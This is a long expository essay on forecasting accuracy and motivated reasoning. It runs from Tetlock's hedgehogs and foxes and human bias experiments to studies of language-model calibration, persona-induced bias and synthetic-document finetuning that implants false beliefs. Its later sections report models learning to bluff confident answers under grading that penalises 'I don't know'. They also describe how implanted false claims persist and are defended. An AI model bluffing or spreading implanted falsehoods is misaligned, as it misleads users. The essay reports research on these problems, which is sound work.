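| It was the right mistake | "Better to prepare for a tariff that never comes." |
| Bad luck | "I did leave a small chance that it wouldn't happen." |

Tetlock found several of these defenses in the argument over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When American forces failed to find weapons of mass destruction, some supporters of the invasion said the weapons would still turn up, or that someone had moved them to Syria. Others admitted they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said it had been prudent to do so.

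Most of the defences work as auxiliary hypotheses, and any of them may be true. An expert who learns that a cabinet rejected a tariff by one vote has some reason to keep a theory that predicted the tariff, so a smaller update than Tetlock calculated is not always a mistake. But luck and close votes should produce undeserved successes about as often as undeserved failures, and experts seldom discounted their successes. They were also reluctant to let their rivals claim near misses. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did, especially after serious mistakes.

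Tetlock had seen the pattern at the start of his research. In the 1980s, American liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When Gorbachev rose to power and the Soviet Union collapsed, both sides rationalised their wrong predictions in bizarre ways, according to a summary of Tetlock's talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure".

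Experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and their rivals' forecasts as less accurate. Hedgehogs misremembered more than foxes did, and forgetting their errors made it hard to learn from them.

### What can be said for hedgehogs

Hedgehogs make bolder forecasts than foxes, so when something surprising happens, a hedgehog has often predicted it. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock consider this the most plausible defence of hedgehogs, but point out that hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms. They say that whether the hits justify the false alarms is a value judgment.

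For example, suppose a hedgehog gives a 90% chance to each of ten unexpected export bans and a fox gives each 20%. Two of the bans happen. The hedgehog's Brier score is 0.65 and the fox's is 0.16, yet the hedgehog can truthfully claim to have predicted two bans that the fox thought unlikely. Even a company that loses ten times as much from being caught unprepared as from a false alarm would gain nothing by choosing the hedgehog here. It should prepare for any ban with a chance above 1 in 11, so it would prepare for all ten using either set of forecasts. The hedgehog would help such a company only by identifying bans to which the fox gave almost no chance.

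Tetlock tried adjusting the scores in the hedgehogs' favour by giving extra credit for correct forecasts made with extreme probabilities, allowing for the difficulty of the questions, and giving partial credit for near misses. Credit for near misses helped hedgehogs most because they had more misses, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap.

The economist John Cochrane offered another defence of hedgehogs. He argued that they understand causes and would do well at conditional forecasts, such as "if steel imports surge, the government will impose a tariff". Tetlock had mostly asked whether events would happen, and someone who understands tariffs may still fail to foresee a surge in imports. Gardner and Tetlock doubt this defence, partly because experts are no better or worse at predicting policy changes, which are the usual conditions, than at predicting the results. This reply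 is weak, because experts who got the results wrong because they had got the conditions wrong would be bad at predicting both. Gardner and Tetlock agree that the idea deserves a test but warn that it would be hard to carry out, since a forecaster can always insist that the conditions were not quite met.

Imagining scenarios distorted foxes' probability estimates more than hedgehogs'. Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail the different ways events might unfold, hoping this would make them more open-minded. Instead, they judged each scenario more likely once they had pictured it, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to their original figures, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. The exercise did not change hedgehogs' accuracy, but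 limited evidence suggests it made foxes less accurate.

A forecaster whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100% is incoherent in the sense used by Dawid. If a fox gives the three possible outcomes of a trade dispute probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, they should consider $1.20 a fair price for three tickets, one for each outcome, of which exactly one will pay $1. Hedgehogs, the less accurate group, were more coherent in this exercise because they dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theory.

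### The Good Judgment Project

Starting in 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with five university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of its volunteers on 199 events over two years. Their Brier scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so for yes-or-no questions they are twice as large as the ones used so far. The volunteers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who spread probability evenly over the outcomes.

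The table shows how strongly various measures correlated with Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A negative correlation means greater accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −0.30 |
| Pattern-recognition test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests | −0.18 and −0.20 |
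| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Hedgehog score | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |

Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's own beliefs. Its correlation of −0.10 means it accounted for about 1% of the differences in accuracy, and for less after the researchers controlled for intelligence, knowledge and working conditions. They reported this correlation as statistically significant, but not the one for the hedgehog score. However, the two are almost the same size, and with 743 people a correlation of 0.09 would normally also pass the 5% significance test.

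The link is much weaker than readers of Tetlock's book might expect, perhaps partly because the tournament attracted few real hedgehogs. Mellers and colleagues describe their measure as a single question with five possible answers, but the scores they report run from 1.9 to 6. Those scores fit a longer questionnaire that the Good Judgment Project described to its participants, scored from 1 for a fox to 7 for a hedgehog. If they used that scale, the average of 3.82 was slightly on the fox side, and about 95% of people would have scored between 2.7 and 4.9. With almost everyone near the middle, the study cannot show much about strong hedgehogs.

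In *Role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) found experimentally that open-minded people collected more information, which accounted for their better performance. Open-mindedness would then help little when everyone has the same facts.

Frequent updating had by far the strongest correlation with accuracy, partly because people who revise a forecast do so later, when more is known. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared. The measure also counts only how often people made a new forecast, not whether they moved in the right direction or far enough.

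The evidence for teams and training is better, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to guard against clinging to old beliefs. It improved accuracy, but the results do not separate the effect of the lesson about old beliefs from the effects of the other two.

### From human experts to an AI

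Tetlock did not assign experts their style of thinking, so hedgehogs may have differed from foxes in other ways that made them less accurate. The hedgehog-fox scale also measures a preference for simple explanations, which is different from having a fixed framework. An expert who updates by even 19% of the amount Bayes' rule requires does not have a prior of 1. An AI with a fixed framework might therefore do worse than the average hedgehog, or much better if its framework happened to be true.

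Tetlock's hedgehogs held many different theories, which could not all be right. Their average score shows how people do when they commit to one theory of politics without a reliable way to choose it, not how someone with a well-tested theory would do. The narrow statistical models at the top of his ranking each applied one formula to case after case, yet they beat the foxes easily. They took their numbers from past data and could not explain away errors. A trade analyst built like that could be useful even though it would never consider a second theory.

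Some of the causes of the hedgehogs' errors may not apply to an AI. Experts have reputations and fans, and the more prominent experts in Tetlock's study were more overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he named serious overconfidence as the book's major finding. An AI doesn't need publicity, and its users can keep an exact record of its forecasts instead of relying on memory. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many pundits' explanations of why they were nearly right. We can't tell from data on human experts whether a model has picked up this habit.

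Tetlock's methods are easier to apply to AI than his results. A user can ask an AI how probable an outcome is under its favourite theory and under a rival, wait for the outcome, and measure how much the AI's confidence in the theory changes after successes and after failures. Researchers can also run an experiment that Tetlock could not, by giving a single framework to one copy of a model but not to a second copy and asking both the same questions. Any consistent difference in accuracy must then come from the framework.

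## Experiments on motivated reasoning in people

Tetlock's hedgehogs barely changed their minds after failed forecasts, but his records don't show why. Some may have wanted to keep their theories, while others may have been so sure of them that they put a single failure down to bad luck. Psychologists have tried to separate these causes in the laboratory. The difference matters for an AI because it may have no wishes but can still start out sure of a theory.

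### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. People with accuracy goals want to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, while people with directional goals want to reach a particular one, as when a defendant's mother wants to conclude that her child is innocent.

Kunda argued that wanting to reach a particular conclusion affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People who want to believe that they will do well at university may recall their past successes more readily than their failures, and feel that they have weighed the evidence fairly. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer.

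Accuracy goals often reduce bias. People who expect to justify their judgments to others rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Tetlock found in the 1980s that this worked only if people learned before seeing the information that they would have to justify themselves. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their judgment, made no difference.

Critics in the 1970s argued that in every experiment of this kind, people might have drawn self-serving conclusions because these fitted what they already believed, not because they wished them to be true. Kunda accepted that this was a serious problem for much of the evidence, including the best-known experiment.

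### The capital punishment experiment

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published that experiment in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design in an appendix to their own replication. Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 of 151 Stanford undergraduates who had firm and consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods, some criticisms and the replies to them. They rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people.

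| Group | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 (24 people) | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 (24 people) | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 (50 people) | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 (68 people) | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both years, each group rated the study that agreed with it more highly. After reading both studies, the Stanford supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and the opponents 1.7 points less favourable, so the same mixed evidence had apparently moved their views further apart. Yet when students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards it. They turned against the unwelcome result only after reading the criticisms. Kunda took this as a sign that people accept unwelcome evidence if they can't refute it.

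Guess and Coppock reproduced both the ratings and the reported shifts, but they doubt that the evidence made anyone's opinions more polarised, because the students had estimated how much their own opinions had changed. They say no replication that compared opinions measured before and after has found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation in what people reported about their views on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

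The original design also had no comparison group, because all 48 students read the same mixture of evidence. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people (686, according to the later *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*) to read two reports, each of which found that the death penalty deters crime, found the reverse or was inconclusive. Reading two reports for deterrence rather than two against it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. It also raised support for the death penalty, by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

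Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three experiments, 23 of their 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. These are averages, so a few people may have moved the other way, and reading a summary of research is calmer than arguing with an opponent. But the results suggest people can judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still shift their views towards it.

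### Seeking and disputing arguments

Taber and Lodge (2006) studied how people choose and examine arguments about affirmative action and gun control, in two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The researchers told the students to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the issue to others, which should have encouraged accuracy.

In one task, each student opened 8 of 16 hidden arguments, knowing only which organisation supplied each one, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. Students who knew a lot about politics chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. In another task, all the students rated the same four arguments for a policy and four against it. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views generally rated their own side's arguments as stronger. The least knowledgeable students and those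 with the weakest views mostly showed little or no bias of this kind.

Knowledgeable participants and strongly committed ones also spent 25–50% longer reading arguments they disagreed with. When students in the second experiment were asked to list their thoughts, they listed more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of these were objections. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) had already reported the same pattern of longer reading and harsher judgment. Every objection might be sound, but the participants would still be biased because they didn't look as hard for faults in the arguments they liked.

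### One table with two meanings

Kahan and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of numbers from an invented trial of a skin cream. Such a table has a correct reading, whereas people can dispute how good an argument is.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which shows that people who used the cream were less likely to improve. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* explains that a common error is to compare 223 with 107 and ignore the other numbers. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the data showed the cream worked. Others saw a table showing whether crime had fallen or risen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns,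 and the headings were again swapped for some of them.

Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Among the most numerate 10%, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to be right when the data favoured their side than when they favoured the other side. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills selectively, to defend the views of their political group.

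The claim that numeracy makes the bias worse has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported a failed replication, but Kahan objected, in an email printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their sample and design differed from his. To address this kind of objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable, and tested five political issues. People were 9 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped equally whether or not it did. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 among the more numerate, the reverse of the original pattern. Stagnaro and colleagues count one success, six failures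 and three mixed results among earlier independent replications.

The basic bias has fared better, although *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of it among 1,114 people who read similar tables about the pandemic. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) found it in Britain, using an invented study of whether Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Perhaps many people fall back on what they already believe when they can't work out the answer. They need not want that answer to be true, since it is reasonable for someone who has to guess to choose what seems likely.

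### What a strong prior can explain

A strong prior can also explain the ratings in the capital punishment experiment. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Suppose also that half of all studies are sound and find the truth 80% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the reader should give a study that finds no deterrence only a 34% chance of being sound, compared with 60% for a study that finds deterrence.

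The reader is therefore right to trust the unwelcome study less, but should still lower their confidence in deterrence from 90% to 83%. A second study that finds deterrence would bring them back to 90%. An opponent who started at 10% would instead trust the deterrence study less, and would end up back at 10%. Reasonable distrust can produce lopsided ratings like the students', but in this example it does not push the two readers further apart.

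Two rational people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence if they also disagree about what it means. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some facts affect the probability of others, to work out when this should happen. Depending on the case, two people with opposing beliefs should both become more confident, both become less confident, or move in the same direction. The paper's experiment suggested that people tend to change their beliefs in the directions the theory predicts. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), the same researchers found that polarisation was relatively common among the models they considered.

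Suppose a ministry denies that the steel lobby had any part in a new tariff. Two trade analysts agree that an honest ministry would deny this 80% of the time if the lobby had played no part, and 20% of the time if it had. They also agree that for an evasive ministry the figures would be 20% and 80%, because it mostly denies things when it has something to hide. But one analyst trusts the ministry, and the other suspects it is evasive.

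| | Suspicious analyst | Trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the ministry is evasive | 80% | 20% |
| Probability that the lobby was involved, before the denial | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a denial if the lobby was involved | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chance of a denial if it was not | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Probability that the lobby was involved, after the denial | 89% | 11% |

The suspicious analyst's 0.68 is 0.8 × 0.8 for an evasive ministry plus 0.2 × 0.2 for an honest one. Both analysts applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same denial, yet they moved further apart. With more denials, the suspicious analyst would approach 94% and the trusting one 6%, because an evasive ministry with something to hide and an honest one with nothing to hide issue denials equally often. To settle the matter, the analysts need a different kind of evidence, such as the minutes of the ministry's meetings.

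This defence of polarisation works only if the suspicious analyst would have dropped from 80% to 65% had the ministry said nothing. Beforehand, the analyst gave a denial a 61% chance, so the weighted average of its two possible later probabilities, 89% after a denial and 65% after silence, is 80%. A Bayesian's current probability always equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later, which mathematicians call the martingale property. An analyst that treated a denial as a sign of guilt and silence as an admission would break this rule and make Adler's mistake.

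In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that real political beliefs break the rule too, because people's views often change in predictable ways. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst adds that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, predictable polarisation is irrational whatever a person's background beliefs. Dorst concludes, however, that these assumptions are wrong and that people who polarise predictably may still be rational.

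### Telling a wish from a prior

To separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior, an experimenter needs people who hold the same beliefs but want different things to be true. Kunda tried this in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although male and female heavy consumers presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. A wish to be healthy can explain this pattern more easily than a prior about caffeine can.

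Researchers can also randomly assign which conclusion people want to reach. Kunda describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance that a car in a hit-and-run accident was green. They were told how reliable the witness was and what share of cars were green, a fact people usually ignore. Those asked to answer as the lawyer for the green-car company did use that share, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. They had a side to defend but no special beliefs about the accident. Kunda cautions that they may just have thought harder, since the experiment did not show whether they would also have used the share of green cars when it hurt their case.

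Random assignment can't isolate the effect of people's wishes if it also changes their beliefs. In another experiment, researchers told people at random that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity. Those told they had done badly were less convinced by research supporting the test. But people who already had good evidence that they were socially sensitive could reasonably doubt a test that gave them a low score.

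Stagnaro and colleagues used statistics to separate political identity from what people already believed about each policy's effects. People were 8 percentage points more likely to be right if the correct answer suited their politics, and 6 points more likely if it suited their prior beliefs. Some of the 8 points may reflect beliefs the survey didn't measure. But together with the caffeine experiment, the result suggests that wishes have a modest effect of their own.

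Poor calibration can't establish motivated reasoning either. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2021) imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and will toss it 100 times. A rational person gives each toss a 60% chance of heads, but the tosses will land all heads or all tails, so the forecasts will be poorly calibrated. An AI's forecasts can likewise go wrong together if they depend on one framework.

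### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair often doesn't reduce their bias, perhaps because they think they already are fair. The students Taber and Lodge studied were biased despite being told repeatedly to be fair. Kunda lists several other studies in which urging people to be accurate did not remove a bias, including a 1984 paper by Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston.

Lord, Lepper and Preston used the capital punishment materials again to test a more specific instruction. They told some participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This "consider the opposite" instruction reduced the bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. That fits Kunda's view that an accuracy goal helps only when people have a better way of reasoning available, because the instruction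 gives them one.

Readers should not always judge the two studies equally sound. The reader who was 90% sure of deterrence was right to give the study that contradicted this belief a 34% chance of being sound and the study that supported it a 60% chance. Such a reader can check whether the gap is larger than their prior justifies, and whether they looked for faults in the supporting study at all.

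### An AI with a prior but no wishes

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments with language models in place of people and did not find the human pattern. But even without wanting a particular conclusion, an AI with a strong enough prior can distrust studies that contradict its view, consult sources that agree with it, and look for faults only in the opposing evidence.

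Suppose an AI is certain that the death penalty deters murder, and it reads a study that finds no deterrence. Under the same assumptions as before, it gives the study a 29% chance of being sound, slightly lower than the 34% given by the reader who was 90% sure. Someone who compared only their criticisms of the study could hardly tell the AI from the reader. The difference would show only as more such studies came in and the AI, unlike the reader, stayed just as certain.

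Making the AI justify its judgments or consider the opposite would not help, because each judgment already follows correctly from its prior. If told to consider the opposite, it would calculate that a study finding deterrence had a 62% chance of being sound, and it could defend the gap between 62% and 29% with Bayes' rule. The instruction to consider the opposite might still help an AI that is merely confident and has overlooked something.

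## What a trained or assigned viewpoint does to a language model

The imaginary AI that was certain about the death penalty had a prior that anyone could read as a number. With a language model, users have to infer its confidence from its output, and different methods can give different answers.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose the shipping company's analyst is a language model, and the company asks whether the government will restrict steel imports this month. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "Yes" 0.7 and "No" 0.3, the company can treat 70% as its confidence in a restriction. But many firms that sell models do not reveal these probabilities, and the method suits only short answers, because a longer answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among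 them. And if the model first writes out its reasoning and concludes that a restriction is likely, "Yes" will get a probability near 1, however weak the reasoning was.

The company can also ask the model to state a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentage is just more generated text, and the model may have learned to write 90% by imitating confident people.

Or the company can ask the same question 20 times and count the answers. If 14 are "Yes", the confidence is again 70%. Repetition adds information only when the model reasons before answering, since otherwise the count just estimates the token probability. It also costs 20 times as much and can't reveal an error that every run shares. Twenty runs of an analyst with one explanatory framework may agree because they all use that framework.

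In small models, stated percentages can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. But the paper also mentions a 2023 finding that in models tuned on human ratings, stated percentages could be better calibrated than token probabilities, though still too high. So users have to check which measure is more reliable for the model they have.

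### How well calibrated recent models are

Some larger models state useful confidence percentages. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions required precise arithmetic or picturing moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The Brier score here compares the stated percentage with whether the answer was right.

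| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, although several of them were reasonably accurate. The worst score, 0.367, is what a model would get if it always claimed to be certain and was wrong 37% of the time.

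Accuracy alone explains part of a good score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.04 better. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time. A constant confidence of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer did 0.10 better. Varying confidence between questions therefore improved the volunteer's score more than the model's, although one person cannot represent people in general.

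These models date from early 2026 or before. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a later one, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on much harder material. The model picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimated its chance of success on each. The researchers removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was paired at random with one it did not, there was about a 71% chance that it had given the settled one the higher probability, compared with 50% for random guessing. This measures only the ranking, and would be the same if every probability had been 20 points too high.

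### Why a model may learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trace confident errors to the way developers train and grade models. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its training score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, which is a proper score. If a model tended to give its favoured answers too much probability, lowering those probabilities would improve its score, so training tends to remove the excess. Kalai and colleagues prove this for a weak form of calibration involving a single probability threshold.

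A calibrated model of this kind still makes mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because a birthday can't be inferred from other facts about a person and the model learns little from a single mention.

Developers then adjust the model in a second stage, post-training, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers can cause this. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B, C and D have 10% each. A model that chooses each answer as often as it is likely to be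 right succeeds 52% of the time, while one that always chooses A succeeds 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the token "A" towards 1, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

Grading can also discourage models from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth gave partial credit, though its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing errors. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will tend to make them bluff when they don't know the answer.

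Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before answering and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If the model is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should say that it doesn't know. If the model is 95% sure, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer.

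This argument shows that models have an incentive to bluff, but not how much of their overconfidence comes from it. If the company graded the trade analyst's monthly forecasts by Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities, the analyst would have no incentive to bluff in them. It might still bluff in its explanations. If users reward a confident account of why the government acted and give no credit for "the evidence doesn't show why", the analyst will learn to produce an account every month, which it can always do if its framework can explain anything.

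### Models told to take a side

A persona is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person would. *Bias Runs Deep*, a 2023 paper, found that personas can affect reasoning as well as tone. When researchers told a model to answer as a physically disabled person, its scores on reasoning tests were on average 33% lower than when it answered as an able-bodied person.

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that favour the persona's side. They gave eight models eight personas, based on four political and demographic attributes, and set them two tasks from experiments on people. In the first task, personas made the models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In the second, the models had to interpret numerical evidence, including evidence about gun control. Models with political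 personas were up to 90% more likely to be right when the correct answer suited the persona's politics. The 90% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76%. Both figures are the largest effects found, so typical effects must be smaller.

The pattern resembles the one Kahan and colleagues found in people, but the cause may be different. A model given a partisan persona may be following its instructions well by imitating how partisans read such evidence. The harm is the same for a company that wanted only a certain style of commentary, because the model now misreads tables it could otherwise read correctly. Prompts intended to remove the bias were largely ineffective, perhaps because the instruction to be a partisan was still in the prompt.

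Pate and colleagues tried to change the motives of ten models, mostly without giving them a persona, by the same methods the original researchers had used on people. In one of the original studies, some participants read about a 2007 energy law after being told they would have to justify their party allegiance, and others after being told they would have to justify their opinion of the law. The other studies used similar methods on fracking, oil drilling, immigration, tax cuts and education. Pate and colleagues then used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to check whether the conditions that raised or lowered people's support did the same to the models'.

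Only 3 of the 22 correlations that could be calculated were both positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. Another 18 could not be calculated because the models declined too often to give an opinion. Only three models answered often enough in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in none. The evidence against a human-like pattern therefore comes mostly from a few small models.

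Two of the studies also asked for ratings of the arguments on each side. People's support for a policy closely followed their ratings, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 across conditions. For the models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. A model's stated opinion can therefore be only loosely related to how it rates the arguments, which is a reason not to assume that an analyst's written explanation is what produced its forecast.

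The two sets of results are compatible. A political persona gives a model its side's conclusions to aim for, whereas telling a model that it will have to justify an opinion gives it none. The studies also measured different things, since Dash and colleagues counted right answers and Pate and colleagues compared patterns of opinion. However, when Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic personas and repeated the study on fracking and carbon nanotubes, they still found no human-like pattern. So a persona does not reliably make a model reason like the kind of person it describes.

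Persona effects also vary with the model and the wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far a model's answers shifted. They tested 57 attributes on open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Post-training changed the strength of these effects unevenly. In OLMo-3, it amplified most of them but weakened the effect of gender. Patterns found in one model helped little in predicting another's answers. When the researchers reworded the prompts, new measurements predicted the answers better than the old ones in all six pairs of models tested. A company that finds its prompted analyst unbiased should test it again after changing the prompt or the model.

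### Beliefs put in by training

A developer can instead train a viewpoint into the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply training can implant a false claim, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. They count a model as believing a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

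For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with putting the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, and with directly editing the weights that seemed to store the original fact.

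Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Prompting and training both led the model to apply the false claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for an oven. The researchers also challenged the model by telling it that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the claim when challenged, but the trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Making another trained model reason for longer had almost no effect, and that model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

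The researchers implanted 24 false claims of four kinds, and the result depended on how plausible the claim was. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out implanted falsehoods in a smaller model.

| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Did the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | No |
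| Event before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept | Usually |
| Plain contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Usually |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to check a text that stated it. Training worked better for claims to which the original model had assigned a higher probability, and this initial probability accounted for about 60% of the differences between claims on most measures.

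The training documents instilled false beliefs about equally well whether they were attributed to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Even a notice at the top of each document, saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened belief in only the most absurd claims. But training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true did not make it believe the claim.

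Slocum and colleagues also confronted the trained models with established facts that contradicted the implanted claim. The models often replied that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding" and accepted both the facts and the claim. Popper objected to this kind of rescue of a theory from contrary evidence. But the models' belief in the false claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, so the implanted beliefs were not fixed in the sense of having a prior of 1.

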